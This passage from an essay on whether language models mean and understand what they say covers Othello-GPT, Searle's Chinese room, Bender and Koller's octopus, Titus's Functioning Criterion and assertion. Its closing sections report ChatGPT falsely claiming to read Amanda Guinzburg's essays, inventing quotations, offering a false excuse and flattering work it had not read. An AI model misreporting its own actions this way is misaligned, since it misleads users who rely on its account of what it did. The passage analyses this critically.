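| Teleosemantic | The state may meet the first condition | The state does something that training could select for | Evidence that training selected it for carrying this information |
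| Conceptual role | Little, since a probe isn't part of the model | The state has a role, if the effects are what would follow from its supposed content | A way to fix which things the state is about |
| Interpretationist | Nothing on Dennett's version, something on Lewis's | Better predictions of what the system would do in other circumstances | An overall interpretation that makes the system rational |

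Othello-GPT does fairly well on each of these theories. Its states carry information about the board, its training rewarded predictions that depend on the board, and changing a state has the effects we would expect. But the states may have less content than they appear to. Most of the games were only lists of computer-generated moves, so there were no physical pieces for the states to track, and the "board" is a position in an abstract game. A state about Robespierre would have to be connected with a particular man who lived in Paris, and the Othello experiments don't show how a model could have such a state.

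In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) draws a similarly limited conclusion from work on larger models. Rhee argues against treating reference as a single link from a word to a thing. People show that they are referring to Paris by distinguishing it from Paris, Texas, accepting corrections, and continuing to talk about the same city. Rhee calls this whole pattern a referential profile, and suggests that training turns the traces of such patterns in human text into numerical relations inside a model. On this view, the features researchers have found in models for particular people and places are indirect evidence that models have reference derived from human practice, but not that they refer as people do.

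This fits the evidence better than the claim that researchers have found a model's beliefs. A profile could also explain why a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to descriptions of the bridge as well as to its name. But a person could have many of the abilities Rhee lists for Saint-Just as well as for Robespierre, and only a difference in the profiles, or in their histories, could make one of them about Robespierre. Rhee's account describes how reference might work inside a model more fully than it explains why a state refers to one thing and not another.

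### Planning a word and meaning something by it

The state that corresponds to "rabbit" is the closest thing to an intention in these experiments. It occurs before the model writes the word, influences the words leading up to it, and seems to help produce it. On Millikan's theory, the state could have the function of producing a line that ends in "rabbit" if training selected such states because they helped the model rhyme. Lewis could count it as an intention if it also combined with suitable beliefs and desires, for example by changing when the model had reason to avoid the word. A conceptual-role theorist would look for the same flexibility.

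But an intention to write "rabbit" isn't a communicative intention. A poet who chooses a rhyme while alone may not intend anyone to believe anything, and a forger may plan every word of a letter to conceal who wrote it. To meet Grice's three conditions, a model would need states about its readers that affect what it writes in the right way.

Language models may have some of the components of intentional states. Wentao Zhu and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could decode from a language model's activity what different characters in a story believed, and that changing this activity changed the model's answers about those beliefs. In a conversation, a model might similarly have one state for what the user believes and another for what she will believe after reading its answer. Researchers could then alter the second state and see whether the model chose different words to produce the altered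 belief.

That would still not test Grice's last clause, which requires the speaker to intend that the audience respond because they recognise her intention. Researchers could compare cases in which the user will take a statement on trust with cases in which evidence will convince her, whoever provides it. A model with a communicative intention should treat these cases differently because of a state about the user's recognising what it is trying to do. If the model merely adjusted its wording to the sort of answer raters had liked, altering such a state would make no difference. None of the experiments on Othello, rhymes or inserted words tested for such a state.

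Interpretationists may not think that an intention has to correspond to a particular internal state. For example, someone tells a chatbot that she is about to mix bleach with ammonia, and it warns her that the mixture gives off poisonous gas. If she misunderstands, it tries other words, and if she replies that she already knows, it stops. We can predict all this quite well by assuming that it intends to inform her, and on Dennett's version of interpretationism it doesn't matter whether the intention corresponds to any one vector. Someone who holds a causal or teleosemantic theory will want to know which state produces the warning and how the model came to have it. The two sides could agree about everything the chatbot does in the conversation and still disagree about whether it meant to warn her.

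## From meaningful output to understanding

A person can read out a meaningful sentence without understanding it. Suppose a cleaner who knows no Polish reads the label on a bottle of bleach over the phone to a Polish colleague, who learns from it not to mix the bleach with ammonia. A chatbot that outputs the same warning might also not understand it, whether its words get their meaning from convention or from its training text.

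The cleaner will understand the Polish sentence a little better if her colleague tells her what it means. She can learn this because her colleague explains it in English, which the cleaner already understands. Nobody learns a first language by translation, so even if understanding a language is knowing what its words and sentences mean, we still have to say what her knowledge of English consists in. It could be a set of abilities, or it could require mental states that are about bleach and ammonia.

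### Inferring and recognising

In 1997 the philosopher Diego Marconi distinguished inferential from referential competence with words. Inferential competence is the ability to connect a word with other words, for example by defining it or working out what follows from a sentence that contains it. Referential competence is the ability to apply the word to things. Someone who has read about aardvarks may know that they are nocturnal mammals that eat termites, but not recognise one at the zoo. A toddler with a picture book may recognise the animal but be unable to say anything else about it.

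*Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) suggests that models trained only on text know something of what words mean, just as a person can know something of what "aardvark" means without being able to point one out. The evidence for inferential competence is fairly good. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites the models' excellent definitions, paraphrases and summaries, and their success in tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It calls their referential competence more controversial.

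Some critics think even the inferential ability is shallower than it looks. Anyone who understands "The dog chased the aardvark" can also understand "The aardvark chased the dog", however unlikely the event. These critics argue that neural networks can handle new sentences only if the sentences are similar enough to the training data. This is a claim about behaviour, so researchers can test it, and the answer could change from one generation of models to the next.

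A speaker's word can refer to something even if the speaker lacks referential competence with it. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though Luke couldn't have picked him out in a photograph. So a model's words could refer even if the model couldn't recognise anything. Understanding a language also doesn't seem to require referential competence with every word. A woman blind from birth can't pick out red things by sight, but she understands English, including most of what people say about red.

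Many chatbots now accept photographs as well as text, and they can usually tell an aardvark from an anteater, so they have some of both abilities. Someone who identifies understanding with these abilities should say the chatbots understand the word "aardvark" to some degree. John Searle would have disagreed, because he thought a system could have all the right abilities and understand nothing.

### The Chinese room

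*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he didn't, although the story leaves this out.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in, and he identifies them all by their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols that come in are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them.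 Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough to understand Chinese.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This answer isn't conclusive, because a whole can lack a feature that one of its parts has. For example, a house doesn't keep time just because a clock inside it does. So even if the man doesn't understand Chinese, something in him might. Searle replied that the Chinese part of the man would know only that one squiggle follows another. Here he was assuming what his opponents deny, though he could fairly complain that they had given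 no independent reason to think the system understands.

Another reply is that the program needs contact with the world. Suppose that some of the incoming symbols come from a robot's camera and some of the outgoing ones move its arms and legs. The man in the room follows his rules as before and knows nothing about the robot. Searle thought that the man would understand no more than before. In Searle's view, the program lacks intentionality, or states that are about something. He held that human brains have it because of their biology, and left open whether other materials could produce it.

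Searle concludes that running a program is not enough by itself for understanding, and many of his opponents could accept that. On a teleosemantic theory, for example, a trained model might still have states with content because of its history. Searle could reply that a man might acquire his rules through long training and still not understand Chinese. That is plausible, but it again concerns only the man and leaves open whether the larger system understands.

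### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that language models lack understanding. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that is very good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

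The octopus handles small talk well enough. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often replied that way to similar messages. But when a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has never encountered sticks or bears and has no useful advice to send.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation *M* between expressions and communicative intents:

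*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*.

A pair (*e*, *i*) belongs to *M* if people can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. Understanding *e* means working out *i* from it. The messages on the cable contain only expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus can't learn which intents go with these expressions, however long it listens, and that the same is true of a model trained only to predict text.

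Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning if its training data linked text to photographs, or recorded whether people had succeeded in communicating. For Searle, photographs would only be more symbols for the man in the Chinese room to sort. Training a model on captioned pictures might therefore answer Bender and Koller's objection, but it would not answer Searle's.

Bender and Koller's conclusion doesn't follow just from the fact that the intents aren't in the data. Astronomers have never seen the inside of the sun, but they have worked out much about it from its light. Text similarly bears traces of the intents that led people to write it. Bender and Koller could answer that astronomers already knew some physics, whereas the octopus knows only the messages. Putnam's permutations offer them some support, since many ways of pairing words with objects fit any body of text.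 But a permutation leaves every sentence as it was, so it can't explain why the octopus gives bad advice.

### Bears and sums

The story also suggests how a model trained only on text will behave, and Bender and Koller tested this on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They gave it a plea for help from someone who had a few sticks and was being chased by a bear, and printed the first five continuations. One advised punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store, and another recommended placing the sticks over one's head. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and one continuation contained no number. Bender and Koller argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

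The prediction about sums failed almost at once. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3, also trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers without a mistake after seeing some examples in its prompt. Today's chatbots do far harder mathematics and give sensible advice about bears. They can also often say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping, which Bender and Koller gave as an example of a task that is impossible for a model trained without any link between text and pictures.

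However, most of these recent successes don't count against Bender and Koller's argument, because developers now train chatbots on people's ratings, tests of whether code works, and often captioned pictures, as well as to predict text. Bender and Koller explicitly exempted such data. They even granted that a collection of Java programs might teach a suitable learner something about what Java means, because some of the code includes tests that pair inputs with outputs. GPT-3 is therefore a better test of their argument than the more capable models that followed it.

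GPT-3's success shows that a system can learn to add small numbers by predicting text, but not that it understands addition, since a pocket calculator can add too. Bender and Koller anticipated a similar problem: if a program that had never seen a translated text learned to translate as well as programs trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or it might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender could likewise respond to each new success by saying that the task doesn't require understanding. But if the octopus's success with the bear wouldn't be evidence that it understands, it is hard to see why its failure should be evidence that it doesn't.

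### What explains the output

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, is more concerned with how models work than with what they can do. She proposes that a system understands language only if the content of its states helps to causally explain how it works and what it does. She calls this condition the Functioning Criterion and allows that it may not be sufficient.

A chatbot might output "Aardvarks eat termites" because it has states about aardvarks and termites. On what Titus calls the Statistical Hypothesis, it instead tracks only which words tend to occur together. People often write "aardvark" near "termites" because aardvarks eat termites, so a system that follows the pattern will produce sensible sentences without being sensitive to what they mean. Titus thinks we should accept this hypothesis until someone finds good evidence against it, because it is simpler.

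Titus supports this with evidence about InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had asked the people who rated its answers to prefer truthful ones, and InstructGPT scored twice as well as GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. But nearly all the improvement came from answers such as "I have no comment" to questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Titus infers that the training mostly taught it to hold back certain outputs. She also mentions DALL-E 2, a program that makes images from descriptions. It failed all ten times it was asked for a red ball on a blue pyramid, with the pyramid behind a car and the car above a toaster.

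Both systems date from 2022, and image generators have improved a lot since then. Titus says her argument doesn't depend on what the systems can do. But if the failure with the toaster is evidence for the Statistical Hypothesis, later successes with similar prompts should be at least some evidence against it.

Titus also describes what would change her mind. Researchers would need to propose a causal model of a system in terms of what its states represent, find the corresponding parts of the network, and change them to see whether the output changed as predicted. The model would also have to explain the behaviour better than one that mentions only word statistics. Titus discusses an analysis of this sort by Geiger and colleagues, but the network they studied had learned from hand-labelled examples of the structure they were looking for. The experiments on Othello-GPT come closer to what she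 wants, since that network learned only by predicting moves. Statistics about which moves occur together don't easily explain why altering one square in its internal record of the board leads it to predict moves that are legal on the altered board.

That result is about a board game, and Titus could reasonably ask for similar evidence about aardvarks. However, her two hypotheses may be compatible. If a model predicts words accurately by tracking the things people write about, both the statistics of the text and the content of the model's states help explain its output.

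### Verdicts on the three questions

Philosophers didn't design their theories of linguistic meaning to explain understanding, so these theories answer some questions about a model more directly than others.

| Source of meaning | Do the words mean something? | Does the model mean something by them? | Does it understand them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers' intentions | Yes, if what English speakers generally intend is enough; no, if whoever produces a sentence must have intentions too | Only if it has communicative intentions | No direct verdict, though such intentions seem to require some grasp of what readers will make of the words |
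| Convention | Yes, if the outputs count as sentences of English | No direct verdict, since people can utter an English sentence without meaning anything by it | No direct verdict, though a party to the convention must have beliefs about other speakers |
| Causal history | Yes for names and words like "water", if the model has a deferential intention or doesn't need one | No direct verdict, since a name can refer when its user isn't talking about anyone | No direct verdict, since Luke knows almost nothing about Peano |
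| Derived from earlier texts | Yes, as far as the words and grammar carry the meaning over | No, if derived meaning is all there is | No reason to think so, since a photocopier also passes on meaning |

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton notes that philosophers with different theories mostly agree about how models behave but disagree about what else a speaker needs. Leighton therefore suggests asking which requirements matter for a particular purpose. Whether a chatbot has communicative intentions may not matter to a tourist who asks it whether Paris is the capital of France, but it matters a great deal if he wants to know whether the chatbot lied to him.

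### Taking a chatbot's word for it

Asserting a sentence takes more than uttering it with its ordinary meaning. Green follows J. L. Austin in distinguishing two further steps. A person who knows what "Mbwa anabweka" means and utters it with that knowledge has said that the dog barks, which Austin called a locutionary act. If she also commits herself to its being true, she has made an assertion, which is one kind of illocutionary act. An actor who speaks the line on stage performs the locutionary act without asserting anything. Green leaves open whether language models can take either step.

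In Leighton's terms, a chatbot responds to the norm that assertions should be true, but it isn't answerable for its claims as a person would be. If it outputs "Lyon is the capital of France" and a user objects, it will usually withdraw the claim. But if an airline's chatbot promises a passenger a refund that the airline then refuses, she will complain to the airline. The promise may well count as the airline's, as a printed timetable does. It is less clear that anyone has asserted what a general-purpose chatbot outputs, at least until a user copies the answer into a report and signs it.

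Whether a language model vouches for its output affects what readers can reasonably believe. Stone and Stojnić cite the journalist Ezra Klein, who needed a camp for his children on two odd days. GPT-5 gave him almost a dozen options, all of them real, and his children enrolled in one. If a friend had recommended the camp, her vouching for it would have been part of Klein's reason to believe her. If GPT-5 vouches for nothing, he needs a different reason, such as its record on similar questions or a phone call to the camp.

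People rely on thermometers in this way, without treating the reading as testimony. But a good thermometer's accuracy stays about the same from day to day, whereas a chatbot can be reliable about capital cities and unreliable about an essay it hasn't retrieved, and its wording may be equally confident in both cases.

We can also ask a human witness how she knows. When ChatGPT offered to pick out Amanda Guinzburg's strongest essays, she asked how it would know which they were. It answered, "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would." That answer was also false, so asking didn't help.

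### A model's statements about itself

When Guinzburg became suspicious and asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays, it answered, "I am actually reading them." If this sentence has its ordinary meaning, it seems to be false. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and it isn't clear whether that is the program, the character the program plays, or nothing at all. But neither the program nor the character had read the essays, so the sentence is false if "I" refers to either.

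A sentence can have truth conditions that concern its producer without expressing any state she is in. Suppose the cleaner reads her colleague another Polish sentence, which means "I have a headache". It is true if she has a headache. But even if she does, the sentence doesn't express her headache or give her colleague a reason to think she has one, because she would have read out the same words if she had felt fine.

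A model's statement about itself is good evidence of the state it describes only if that state affects whether the model makes the statement. People who comment on essays have usually read them, and they often say so. Training on what people write could therefore make a model likely to output "I am actually reading them" whether or not it has opened the files. Similarly, a model trained to output "I have no feelings" will do so whether or not the sentence is true.

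We can sometimes check a model's claims about what it has done. A record of which web pages the program retrieved would show whether it could have read an essay. After Guinzburg pointed out that it had made up quotations, ChatGPT apologised and said that it could usually read articles on Medium but had failed to retrieve one from Substack. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read the Medium articles either, so its explanation was plausible but false. Claims about a model's internal states are harder to check. Researchers can alter a state and see whether the model's statement changes, but the concepts Lindsey inserted produced correct reports only some of the time.

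ChatGPT also called one of Guinzburg's essays "a stunning piece". People normally say this only if they have read a piece and been impressed. The essay may well be stunning, so the sentence could be true, but it doesn't express anyone's judgement. Stone and Stojnić don't think developers should respond by building chatbots with mechanisms that make such statements true. They would prefer ChatGPT to have told Guinzburg something quite different, perhaps that it would summarise the statistical patterns that distinguish her writing and how these relate to measures of readers' interest. But training could also make a model output that description, whether or not it was accurate.
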